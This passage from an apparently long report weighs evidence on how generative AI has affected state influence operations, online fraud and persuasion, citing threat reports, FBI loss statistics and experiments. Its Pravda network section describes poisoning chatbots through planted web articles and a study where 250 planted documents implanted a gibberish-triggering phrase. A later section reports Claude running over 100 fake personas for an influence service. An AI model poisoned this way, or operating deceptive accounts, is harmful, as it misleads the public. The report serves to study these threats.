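| February 2025 | Sponsored Discontent, from China | Articles on Latin American news sites | 4 |
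| June 2025 | STORM-2035, probably Iranian | Short comments on X | 1 |
| 2026 | IBI, a fake think tank | Research papers and posts | Low 3 |
| June 2026 | Campaigns linked to China, partly about US data centres | Posts and images | 1 and 2 |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines, from Iran | Articles under invented names | 4 |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines, from Iran | Social media comments | 2 |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark, from Russia | Fake research centre and forgeries | 5 |

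The early operations often had tiny audiences. One of the five in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) was an Iranian media group whose social media accounts had 10, 76 and 274 followers, according to OpenAI. Another was Spamouflage, a Chinese network that investigators had tracked since 2019 and that had rarely reached real people. The Atlas News' *Threat Intelligence Report Shows ChatGPT Use in Influence Operations* (2024) quotes OpenAI's finding that AI-generated content "does not appear to have changed that dynamic".

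Later operations of the same kind did no better. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) found that a typical post had 150 to 350 views and no likes. In June 2026, users linked to China tried to join the American argument about data centres, and the cybersecurity site CyberScoop found little evidence that they attracted attention outside their own network. CyberScoop also noted that OpenAI is not neutral on the subject, because it wants to build data centres. More generally, a finding that ChatGPT hardly helps propagandists is good for OpenAI's reputation. The two high ratings in October 2026 go against that interest, which makes them somewhat more credible.

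Other companies reported similar results. In 2024 Meta wrote that generative AI had given the operations it removed only incremental gains in productivity and content. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of influence operations' use of its Gemini model, and that they used it for research, translation and drafting rather than anything new. Before the 2024 US election, Microsoft observed that nearly all the foreign groups it followed had tried AI content, but many had gone back to simple edits, false captions and stolen logos.

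Microsoft identified more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries making fake content with AI in July 2025, over twice as many as in July 2024. Forecasters in 2021 and 2023 correctly predicted that propagandists would adopt the technology. The ratings cast more doubt on the idea, common in the press, that a large volume of machine-written posts would be enough to reach the public.

### Seven invented writers

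In September 2026 the Port St. Joe Star, a tiny weekly in Florida, ran a column under the name Ervin B. Hoskins about the cost to Americans of the war with Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on October 8, identified the name as one of seven that users in Iran had invented to place almost 100 articles. Syzov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that OpenAI's checking tool identified the columnist's photograph as made with the company's image generator.

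The articles' authors were certainly invented, but many of the articles were opinion pieces, such as the column in Florida. An opinion piece can deceive readers about its author without containing a false fact, so "fabricated news stories", the term used by Ahmed (2026) in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* and by others, is only partly accurate. The operators used ChatGPT to revise long articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. They gave their instructions in Persian and hid their location with VPNs. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a commercial firm working for a client, but it could not identify the client.

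Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the operators language that "looked and felt and read authentic", and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI also credited AI with improving fluency and editorial ability. AI evidently did not help by increasing the volume of articles. Those OpenAI found appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 at a rate of six or seven a month, which two competent writers could manage.

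In July 2020 the Daily Beast exposed at least 19 invented experts on the Middle East who had placed more than 90 opinion articles in 46 publications within about a year. Some of their portraits were computer-generated, but the language models of the time could not have written reliable articles at that length. So a group with good English writers could already do what the Iranian operators did, and apparently in more outlets. The marginal effect of AI in 2026 was probably to let a group without such writers do the same, perhaps more cheaply. Such a group could also have hired a freelance editor, as many foreign authors do.

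The articles' reach is uncertain. Antoniuk reports that they appeared in about a dozen outlets, mostly small and midsize ones, while Syzov reports at least 20. Syzov's count may include outlets that only republished a piece. NPR cites an NBC News count of at least 21 articles in Middle East Monitor, a British publication, which would be about a fifth of the total. The Hoskins posts on Daily Kos, an American political site, are weaker evidence of success because they appeared in a community section where anyone can post without review. On the breakout scale, they are closer to social media posts than to newspaper articles.

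One outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook, but that number is relevant only if the outlet shared the article there. If it did, and 2 percent of its followers saw the post, about 40,000 people would have seen the headline, and fewer would have read the text. OpenAI has published no count of readers, and probably could not obtain one without the outlets' help.

The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. Their articles, which needed a pitch and in most cases an editor's approval, reached outlets with an audience. The comparison is useful because the people, tools and period were the same. Sponsored Discontent had shown the same pattern a year and a half earlier. Its social media posts drew minimal engagement, while its articles appeared in established newspapers such as La República in Peru and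 El Universal in Mexico. Its operators may have paid for space, since one article carried a "sponsored" label and they had asked ChatGPT to translate receipts from a news organisation.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Threat reports describe operations that already use AI, so they do not show what the same people did without it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study in PNAS Nexus, examines a site that operated both before and after it adopted AI. The site, DCWeekly, posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian-backed network, which the BBC and researchers at Clemson exposed in December 2023. At first it mostly copied articles from other outlets. In September 2023 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant, and some of the articles it published still contained traces of the instructions given to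 the model.

Wack and colleagues examined nearly 23,000 articles that the site published before and after it began using AI. Output doubled after the change (ScienceBlog, *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*), and the site covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 880 American adults read articles from both periods. Participants judged the AI-assisted articles to be about as credible and persuasive as the earlier ones (Dolan, 2025, *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*).

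That result is more impressive because professional journalists had written many of the earlier articles for real publications. The model could add a slant and still produce articles that readers found about as convincing. However, the experiment did not test whether anyone would have come across the articles.

It is also less certain that AI caused the doubling than that the doubling occurred. The operators did not run a second site without AI that could serve as a comparison. If they received more money or hired staff that autumn, some of the growth would have happened anyway. AI is still the most likely main cause, given the timing and because the model did the work needed to produce more articles.

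Output only doubled, although a language model could have written a hundred times as many articles for very little money. The operators probably didn't need more. DCWeekly's most successful story was the false claim that associates of Volodymyr Zelensky had bought him two yachts for $75 million. It started with forged documents and a video on an obscure YouTube channel, and DCWeekly made it look like American news. Senator Thom Tillis later said that some had objected to more aid for Ukraine because people would buy yachts with the money. The thousands of other articles helped the site look like a newspaper. A few dozen a day are enough for that, and 5,000 a day would look suspicious.

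The case therefore supports Goldstein and colleagues' expectation of lower costs. It offers little evidence that reach grows with volume, since one invented story, backed by a video and documents, spread more widely than all the filler.

### The Pravda network and chatbots

The Pravda network publishes in far greater volume. In February 2024 Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network, which then had at least 193 websites republishing material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels. It later added sites in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Most of these articles are copied and translated automatically, which doesn't require a language model to write anything.

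Hardly anyone visits the sites. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, reported that the main English site had an average of 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project therefore suggested that the articles might be intended for AI systems, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". If AI companies collect the articles as training data, or if chatbots find them when they search the web, Russian claims could reach people who have never heard of the sites.

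In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request from somebody who wanted to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33 percent of the 450 answers and refuted it in about 48 percent. In 56 answers, or 12 percent, they linked to Pravda articles containing the false claims.

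A study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in August 2025 found much less disinformation. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern and collected 416 answers. About 5 percent repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. These references were concentrated in answers about narrow subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the problem was mostly a "data void", in which a search finds the only source that has written about a subject.

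The two results are compatible because the questions differed. NewsGuard tested claims that the network had already spread and included requests from users with bad intentions, so its 33 percent is the failure rate under difficult conditions, not the chance that an ordinary user gets a false answer. For example, if one question in 10,000 concerned such a claim and chatbots failed a third of the time, one answer in 30,000 would be affected. Both tests are small, and chatbots change often, so neither is a good guide to the models of late 2026.

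Neither test can show that the network changed what a model learned in training. A link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot found it through a live search, and the company can fix that by excluding the site. Material learned in training would be much harder to remove. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that as few as 250 planted documents could teach a model to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. That makes poisoning more plausible than many had assumed. But changing what a model states about the war in Ukraine is a different task, because the planted articles would compete with a great many accurate ones.

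The data-void explanation is only partly reassuring. Chatbots rely on whatever sources exist, so an operator who knows this can invent a story that nobody else has covered. The Pravda network can also reach readers through Wikipedia, which chatbots use heavily. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found nearly 2,000 links to the network's sites there. Pravda does shape chatbot answers to some obscure questions, but there is little evidence that it has corrupted the models in general.

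### Whether distribution is still the bottleneck

Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that distribution, not production, limits misinformation, and most of the evidence from fake accounts supports them. Google had seen campaigns struggle to find an audience even before ChatGPT. Of the more than 50,000 YouTube channels it disabled in 2022 for belonging to Spamouflage, 58 percent had no subscribers, so more videos would not have helped. Russia's Doppelganger campaign imitated Western news sites and experimented with AI, but Meta's analysts wrote in a report quoted by CyberScoop that they had not seen real users on Meta's platform amplify the fake outlets much.

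The Iranian articles are harder to fit into the argument, which treats production and distribution as more separate than they are. Editors who reject clumsy English control part of the distribution, and AI helped the operators get past them. Better text can increase reach when someone with an audience judges it, but it makes almost no difference when an account has no followers. Translation similarly made it easier for Chinese operators to offer articles to Peruvian newspapers, though the operators' money may have mattered more.

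Another Russian campaign, Operation Overload, tries to get fact-checkers to spread its content. Researchers at Reset Tech and CheckFirst counted 230 pieces of its content in the year to June 2024 and 587 in the eight months to May 2025, an almost fourfold increase in the monthly rate, which they linked to free AI tools. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes how the campaign emails its own fakes to hundreds of media and fact-checking organisations and asks them to investigate. A published correction can then show the fake to people who would not otherwise have seen it. Producing more fakes gives the campaign more chances of a response, but they reach a fact-checker's audience this way only if the fact-checker chooses to publish.

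AI can also make a fake organisation look established. The fake think tank IBI had supposed experts and research papers, and claimed a partnership with UNICEF, which UNICEF denied. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* judged its reach modest but its infrastructure substantial. Such an institution may be more useful to its operators after two years than after two months, so the low rating could prove premature.

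AI agents that run many accounts are the most serious challenge to the bottleneck argument. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used its model Claude to manage more than 100 invented people on Facebook and X. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each should like, share or reply to a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though none of their posts went viral. Anthropic expected such services to become more common. The operators in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, but their campaigns rated only 1 or 2.

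Automation saves labour but doesn't attract followers, and platforms can still detect accounts that share equipment or habits. Their enforcement varies widely. Bluesky had suspended 65 percent of the Operation Overload accounts that researchers identified, while X had done very little. Where enforcement is weak, many tiny audiences could add up. If 1,000 accounts each posted ten times a day and each post got 250 views, roughly what STORM-2035 managed, the total would be 2.5 million views a day. Many of those views might come from other bots or the same few people, though, and the campaign might never leave Category 2.

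That example also shows why the low ratings of automated campaigns are weaker evidence than they seem. The breakout scale was designed to detect stories that spread, but agents may be more useful for long conversations with people who never share anything. To test this, a platform would need to count the real users who talked repeatedly with accounts it later removed, and ideally compare their later behaviour with that of similar users. Platforms have the records for such a study, but AI companies and outside researchers do not.

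## Fraud: what complaint statistics and documented cases show

A fraudster can profit from a single person who believes the story, so the shortage of readers that kept most influence campaigns small matters much less here. A cloned voice on the phone doesn't compete with other posts for attention, no fact-checker hears it, and the victim has to believe it only until the payment clears. The fraudster needs little more than a phone number to reach the victim, and the money from one success can cover the cost of many failed attempts.

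Forecasts of AI fraud were more likely to come true than forecasts of AI propaganda, and the experts who ranked AI crimes in 2020 put impersonation near the top. Actual fraud is harder to measure, though, because it happens in private and the statistics depend on what victims notice and report.

### What Deloitte projected

In May 2024 Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses of $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The prediction has an amount, a country and a year, so it is easier to test than most forecasts about fraud.

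Deloitte scored the risk from generative AI for each of the 26 categories that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center used to sort complaints, and assumed a growth rate for each up to 2027. It did this for conservative, base and aggressive scenarios of criminals' use of generative AI. For its assumptions, Deloitte drew on past trends and the opinions of its own fraud specialists. The article doesn't list the scores or growth rates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the projected growth comes from AI and how much from the existing trend.

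In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates an email account and asks a company or its customer to send money. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion in losses from this fraud in 2023. Deloitte estimated that, in an aggressive scenario, email fraud using generative AI could total about $11.5 billion by 2027. If that is a yearly figure, losses would have to grow by about 41 percent a year from 2023 to reach it.

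The $40 billion figure also appears to come from the aggressive scenario, although Deloitte doesn't name the scenario in its text. Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* gives the conservative figure as about $22 billion, and Richardson (2024), in *Scammers Using AI to Clone Voices, Drain Bank Accounts*, gives the base case as $30 billion. The chart in Deloitte's Korean edition, *생성형AI로 증폭되는 은행업계 딥페이크와 금융사기 위험*, shows all three scenarios on an axis that ends at $40 billion, so only the aggressive scenario is left to match that figure.

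Press coverage soon dropped these conditions. Tech Brew's *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts* reported the $40 billion figure without mentioning a scenario. SecurityBrief UK's *AI-powered fraud could cost firms USD $11.5 billion by 2027* (2025) presented its figure as a global projection, though it seems to be Deloitte's estimate for email fraud in the United States.

The FBI recorded $12.5 billion of losses from internet crime of every kind in 2023, so Deloitte's starting point of $12.3 billion must be close to total losses, with or without AI. It is easy to mistake that figure for losses from AI fraud alone, as Richardson does, but it is more sensible to compare Deloitte's figures with total reported losses.

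### Total losses against the projection

Reported losses rose to $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. The table shows the 2025 losses implied by each of Deloitte's scenarios, assuming steady growth, and how fast losses would now have to grow to reach the 2027 figure.

| Scenario | Losses in 2027 | Yearly growth from 2023 | Implied losses in 2025 | Yearly growth needed after 2025 |
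|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About $22 billion | 16% | $16.5 billion | 3% |
| Base | $30 billion | 25% | $19.2 billion | 20% |
| Aggressive | $40 billion | 34% | $22.2 billion | 38% |

Deloitte gives the growth rate for its headline figure as 32 percent, but that would produce only $37 billion.

Total losses were almost exactly on Deloitte's aggressive path in 2024 and between its base and aggressive paths in 2025, when they grew by 26 percent. If that rate continues, they will reach about $33 billion in 2027. A total of $40 billion now looks unlikely, and the conservative figure will almost certainly prove too low. Deloitte gave no probabilities for its scenarios, so they can't be given a Brier score even once the final 2027 total is known.

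This apparently good result is limited evidence that the forecast was right about AI, because losses were already growing quickly before criminals had good chatbots. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, an average of 57 percent a year, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. From 2022 to 2025 they grew by about 27 percent a year. A forecaster in early 2024 who ignored AI and assumed that losses would keep growing at the previous year's rate of 21 percent would have projected $18.4 billion for 2025, which is not much worse than Deloitte's base case.

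The result is very different if the forecast is about losses in which AI played a part. The FBI linked $893 million in 2025 losses to AI. That amount would have to grow almost sevenfold in each of the next two years to reach $40 billion in 2027.

Email fraud, the only category for which Deloitte published a separate forecast, has hardly grown. Losses were $2.9 billion in 2023, $2.8 billion in 2024 and $3.0 billion in 2025, and they would have to nearly double in each of the next two years to reach Deloitte's $11.5 billion in 2027. Deloitte's phrase "could total" might mean a sum over several years, but losses from 2024 to 2027 would add up to roughly $11.5 billion even if email fraud didn't grow at all, which is hard to call an aggressive scenario.

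Deloitte has since published a forecast with clearer terms. It covers authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick victims into sending the money themselves, and uses Federal Trade Commission data. Losses would rise from an estimated $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028 in the baseline scenario, or to $18.2 billion if AI-driven fraud outpaces society's defences. Those increases work out to about 16 and 22 percent a year, much slower than the 34 percent behind the $40 billion forecast. The newer forecast suggests a more cautious view, though it doesn't retract the earlier one because the two count different frauds.

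### How often victims mention AI

The FBI first published a count of AI-related complaints in its report on 2025. There were 22,364, and they accounted for about 2 percent of all complaints and about 4 percent of losses. The share varies by type of fraud.

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2025 | AI-related losses | AI share | Change in all losses since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% | +89% |
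| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% | +3% |
| Tech support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% | +131% |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | +42% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% | +102% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% | +417% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% | +67% |

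Investment fraud makes up 71 percent of the AI-related losses. About 74 percent of them involved cryptocurrency, which fits Scott Alexander's 2023 guess that deceptive chatbots would mainly serve cryptocurrency scams. The breakdown by type leaves out about $95 million of the losses, so some of the shares may be slightly too low.

A fraud type's AI share has no clear relation to its growth. Employment and investment fraud have high AI shares and grew quickly. But losses from tech support and government impersonation more than doubled, and victims of those frauds hardly ever mentioned AI.

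The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI. It does not claim that investigators confirmed the use of AI in each case, although iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as "confirmed". A victim may mention AI because a voice sounded odd or because a news story had suggested it. Someone who lost money to a fake AI trading program would also mention AI, even if the criminals never used any. SecureWorld's *FBI* calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The true total is probably higher, but the $893 million could include some frauds that did not involve AI.

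### Hidden AI or other causes

The share may be small partly because victims can't tell when a scammer is using AI. A chatbot can write a friendly text message or translate it into good English without the recipient noticing any sign of it. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78 percent did not know it. People who don't know they are being defrauded are unlikely to know whether a chatbot wrote the messages.

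The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million and total investment losses of more than $8 billion demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone does not establish this, because it would be the same if criminals had used no AI in the remaining cases.

Fraud may instead have grown for reasons that have little to do with AI. Claims Journal's *FBI Says Cybercrime Costs Rose to at Least $16 Billion in 2024* (2025) attributes most of the 2024 losses to low-tech scams, such as fake investments and deceptive emails. Cybersecurity Dive suggests that investment losses rose by $2 billion that year partly because huge cryptocurrency scams are easy to run. Cryptocurrency was involved in more than half of all reported losses in 2025. Victims can use it to send large sums abroad in minutes, usually with no bank able to reverse the payment.

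The label "low-tech" is unreliable, since an email that looks simple may well have come from a chatbot. The email fraud totals are better evidence because they include every reported case, whether or not the victim recognised AI. Language models are good at writing convincing messages in a manager's style, yet losses from email fraud rose by only 3 percent in two years. Companies may have improved their defences enough to hide any effect of AI. If they didn't, AI added little to this kind of fraud, however many criminals used it.

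The totals for investment fraud can't show how much harm AI added. Suppose AI played a part in half of the 2025 losses, about $4.3 billion. The added harm would be much smaller than that if most of the victims would have lost the same money to a person typing the messages. It probably isn't zero, because AI lets the same number of workers hold more conversations in more languages. Better evidence could come from computers that police seize in raids, or from AI companies' records matched to known victims. Either would show how much of the work AI did, and comparing a group's takings before and after it adopted AI would give some idea of what AI added.

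Under-reporting makes all these totals too low, but accounting for it doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. The Consumer Federation of America estimated true losses in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The estimate apparently multiplies reported losses by a constant, so the AI share is still about 4 percent, and the $6.3 billion is not independent evidence about AI.

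### Countries where losses fell

If AI were the main cause of rising fraud losses, they should have risen in most rich countries, because criminals everywhere could use roughly the same AI tools. But in Britain, losses from authorised push payment fraud fell by 2 percent in 2024, to just over £450 million, and the number of cases fell by 20 percent. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body. The figures cover less than half of the money that criminals stole through payment fraud in Britain that year.

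The Australian government's National Anti-Scam Centre reported a larger fall in losses, of 26 percent, from A$2.74 billion in 2023 to A$2.03 billion in 2024. But police in Singapore recorded an increase from about S$650 million to S$1.1 billion over the same period, partly because a few victims lost very large sums.

The falls show that a country can reduce fraud while the tools available to criminals improve. Jagtiani and colleagues credit British banks' investment in systems that interrupt suspicious payments. Losses might have fallen further if criminals had had no AI, so the falls don't show that AI was harmless. British banks have a stronger reason than American banks to stop a payment, because since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most customers who were tricked into sending money. American banks generally don't have to reimburse such customers.

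### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer and described a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam at first, but then joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

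Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had downloaded genuine videos in advance and added AI-made voices. If so, the criminals did not need fakes that could hold a real conversation, and they could have prerecorded the whole meeting.

This is unusually good evidence that a deepfake made a difference, because the call removed the employee's doubts about the message. It is weaker evidence that AI makes larger thefts possible. In 2015, long before convincing deepfakes were available, the American technology company Ubiquiti disclosed that criminals had taken $46.7 million from a subsidiary in Hong Kong by impersonating employees.

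Arup's loss is nearly as large as the $30 million of AI-related email fraud that the FBI recorded across the United States in 2025. A single similar theft could almost double that figure the following year, even if criminals used AI no more often.

Jagtiani and colleagues misstate the loss in this case as $3.2 million, apparently because they took the figure of 25 million US dollars to be in Hong Kong dollars and converted it.

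Other companies' accounts need more caution. Biometric Update describes a theft of $11 million from an account at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. Victims had accused OKX, but its founder blamed a gang, saying it had used deepfakes to get past facial recognition. OKX had an interest in blaming a sophisticated outsider, and investigations were still under way.

### Cloned voices and family emergencies

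In a family emergency scam, a caller claims that a relative is in jail, in hospital or kidnapped, and that only an immediate payment will help. For years, criminals ran these scams by crying into a bad phone line and letting the victim supply the relative's name. Voice cloning should make the scams more convincing. Thomas Hyslip, a former federal investigator whom Richardson quotes, said that some tools let a criminal clone a voice in about 30 seconds.

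In the best-known case, Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, received a call in January 2023 from a man demanding a ransom. In the background she heard sobbing that she was certain was her 15-year-old daughter's. The daughter was safe, DeStefano paid nothing, and she later described the call to a US Senate committee. Nobody has publicly established whether AI produced the voice, and a terrified parent could mistake another girl's sobbing for her daughter's.

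Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams in 2025, according to the AI section of the FBI's report. That is about 0.02 percent of all reported losses. The true figure must be higher, since many victims never report the crime and others don't suspect that the voice was cloned. But older methods still bring in far more. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over a scheme alleged to have taken $21 million from elderly Americans in about three years. Prosecutors said people in call centres around Montreal posed as arrested grandchildren, and then as their lawyers.

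The forecasters were right that cloning would become cheap and that criminals would use it, but there is little evidence so far that it has caused losses on the scale news coverage suggests. Financial loss is also only part of the harm. DeStefano lost no money, but she spent several minutes believing that her child was about to die.

### Scam centres

Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of internet crime. Organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of it, often from guarded compounds where they force victims of human trafficking to carry out the scams.

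The fraud usually starts with a text message, an advertisement or a match on a dating site. The scammers move the conversation to a private messaging service, build trust over weeks or months and recommend a fake investment platform. The victim sees large profits on the screen and pays in more. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear.

Almost every step involves writing friendly messages in a foreign language, so a language model would be useful throughout. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts that used its models to translate and write messages for a romance and investment scam, apparently run from Cambodia. Deepfakes are also useful, because a worker who has posed as an attractive woman in text messages may have to appear on video. The FBI also describes AI-made videos of celebrities and chief executives that advertise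 fake investment clubs.

The industry was already huge before capable chatbots were widely available, though, and Deloitte estimates that US losses from push payment investment fraud grew more than fourteenfold between 2020 and 2024. Forced labour is cheap, so the compounds may save less by automating than a legitimate call centre would. AI may have a larger effect later, if agents can run the whole conversation and a group no longer needs to imprison hundreds of workers in a building that police can find.

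### Percentages without a base

Many articles about AI fraud rely on very large growth rates. Deloitte quotes a report that deepfake incidents in financial technology rose by 700 percent in 2023. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) gives an increase of 1,740 percent in North American deepfake fraud between 2022 and 2023. Both figures appear to come from Sumsub, which sells identity checks.

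An increase of 700 percent means eight times as many incidents, which could be a rise from 5 to 40 or from 50,000 to 400,000. Without the starting number, nobody can tell whether the problem is large. The starting number is often close to zero in the first years of a new crime, as it was for AI-made political advertisements.

The original counts have further problems. A company that checks identities sees only the attempts made against its own customers. If it signs up several cryptocurrency exchanges, which attract more fraud than most businesses, its count will jump even if criminals haven't changed their behaviour. A better detector will also find more deepfakes. Most of the incidents counted are attempts that the company blocked, so they may have cost nobody any money.

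Companies that sell defences against deepfakes benefit when customers are frightened. Their numbers may still be accurate, and they often notice new methods before the police do. Their data could become evidence if they published how many checks they ran, how many deepfakes they found, and how their customers and detectors changed, so that readers could calculate a rate.

Other figures have a base but don't measure AI-enabled fraud specifically. Jagtiani and colleagues claim that such fraud is increasing and cite as evidence a survey in which 79 percent of institutions had experienced fraud attempts. The survey asked about all kinds of payment fraud, so the figure could have been the same without AI.

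### Whether cheaper attacks reached more people

The most specific idea in Brundage and colleagues' 2018 report was that automation would make it worthwhile to attack people with little money. If each tailored scam attempt costs $2 and one in 1,000 succeeds, a criminal spends $2,000 per victim and must take more than that from each to profit. If AI cuts the cost to 2 cents, the criminal breaks even at $20 per victim. This should produce many more victims and a smaller average loss.

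The average loss per complaint to the FBI rose from about $14,200 in 2023 to $19,300 in 2024 and $20,699 in 2025. Complaints about phishing fell by 36 percent between 2023 and 2025, although those from people over 60 rose from fewer than 3,000 to 48,000. A divergence this large may reflect a change in how people report phishing or how the FBI sorts the complaints.

Complaints are a poor test of this idea, however, because somebody who loses $20 is unlikely to report it to the FBI. The official Crime Survey for England and Wales can pick up small losses because it asks a random sample of people about fraud. It estimated that fraud rose by about a third in 2024, to 4.1 million incidents. In the same year, British banks recorded fewer cases of push payment fraud. An increase in small, unreported frauds would fit both results and Brundage and colleagues' reasoning. The survey can't show whether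 AI caused the increase, because its respondents are no more able than the FBI's complainants to tell whether a person or an AI wrote to them.

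## What experiments and surveys show about persuasion and trust

Incident lists and crime statistics rarely show whether AI changed what anybody believed or did. Experiments can, because researchers randomly assign people to see a fake, an ordinary message or neither, and then compare the groups. These experiments suggest that people are poor at recognising synthetic video and that chatbots can shift political opinions further than most campaign material. But a deepfake deceived no more people than the same lie in writing when researchers compared the two. Most of the effect of a chatbot conversation on people's opinions wears off within months, and surveys show no collapse of trust that began with generative AI.

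### Deepfakes compared with other lies

Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, warned of a spiral in which fakes lead to uncertainty, then distrust, then cynicism. Their evidence came from an experiment, published in 2020, with 2,005 people in Britain. They used BuzzFeed's fake video of Barack Obama, voiced by the actor Jordan Peele. Some participants saw a short clip in which the fake Obama insults Donald Trump, and others saw the full video, which reveals that it is fake.

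Vaccari and Chadwick then asked everyone whether Obama had ever used that insult. The short clips did not make people more likely to say yes, but 35 to 37 percent of those who saw them were unsure, compared with 27.5 percent of those who saw the full video. People who were unsure also had less trust in news on social media. However, every participant saw some version of the fake, and the full video ends with a warning about deepfakes, so the experiment can't show how much people would have trusted the news if they had seen no deepfake.

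In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested whether deepfake video deceives people more than fake audio or text, the comparison that matters most for marginal harm. In autumn 2020 they showed 5,724 Americans a news feed with real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. For some participants they added an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, as a deepfake video, an audio recording or text. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video deceived 42 percent of the people who saw it, the audio 44 percent and the text 42 percent. Within the margin of error, the video also damaged opinions of Warren no more than an ordinary attack advertisement did.

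A fake scandal deceived an alarming 42 percent of its audience, but presenting it as a deepfake video did not make it more deceptive. Lucas thinks people judge a scandal mainly by whether it hurts their own party. If so, more realistic video would make less difference than forecasters expected, though the result applies to the deepfakes of 2020.

Barari and colleagues also asked participants to pick out deepfakes from a set of news clips. Eighty-nine percent of those who saw a fake Trump announcing his resignation recognised it, but only 21 percent recognised a fake Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about tax. A fake shocking enough to change votes is therefore easier to spot. This is less reassuring about fraud, because a finance chief asking for a payment is an ordinary event.

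Travis Ridout's suggestion that voters may absorb a claim from a video they know to be fake has some experimental support. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people what looked like secret footage of an official admitting that he had taken a bribe. Participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). In the second of three experiments, with 275 Americans, the average rating was 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 with a warning that it was a deepfake, and −0.29 for a version in which noise hid the confession. The warning therefore reduced the deepfake's effect by a little over 60 percent.

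Many participants who believed the warning still relied on what they had heard. But the official was fictional, so some may have treated the fake as a clue in a story. Voters, by contrast, already know something about a real candidate, and an obvious caricature may affect them less than a realistic confession.

### Whether people recognise synthetic video and voices

Video generators have improved a great deal since 2020. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed people silent five-second clips of one person speaking, some real and some generated by seven recent video models. Participants recognised 52.6 percent of the fakes, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 percent in two other collections, which consist mostly of altered faces. Nine detectors trained on older fakes also did poorly on the new clips, scoring between 44 and 70 on a scale where guessing gives 50.

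Participants in the study by Shykula and colleagues did better than chance at telling fake clips from real ones. They called 52.6 percent of the fake clips fake, but only 24 percent of the real ones, whereas someone who was guessing would call both fake equally often. If half of the clips were fake, participants would be right about 64 percent of the time. Shykula and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call it near chance and use the subtitle "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore".

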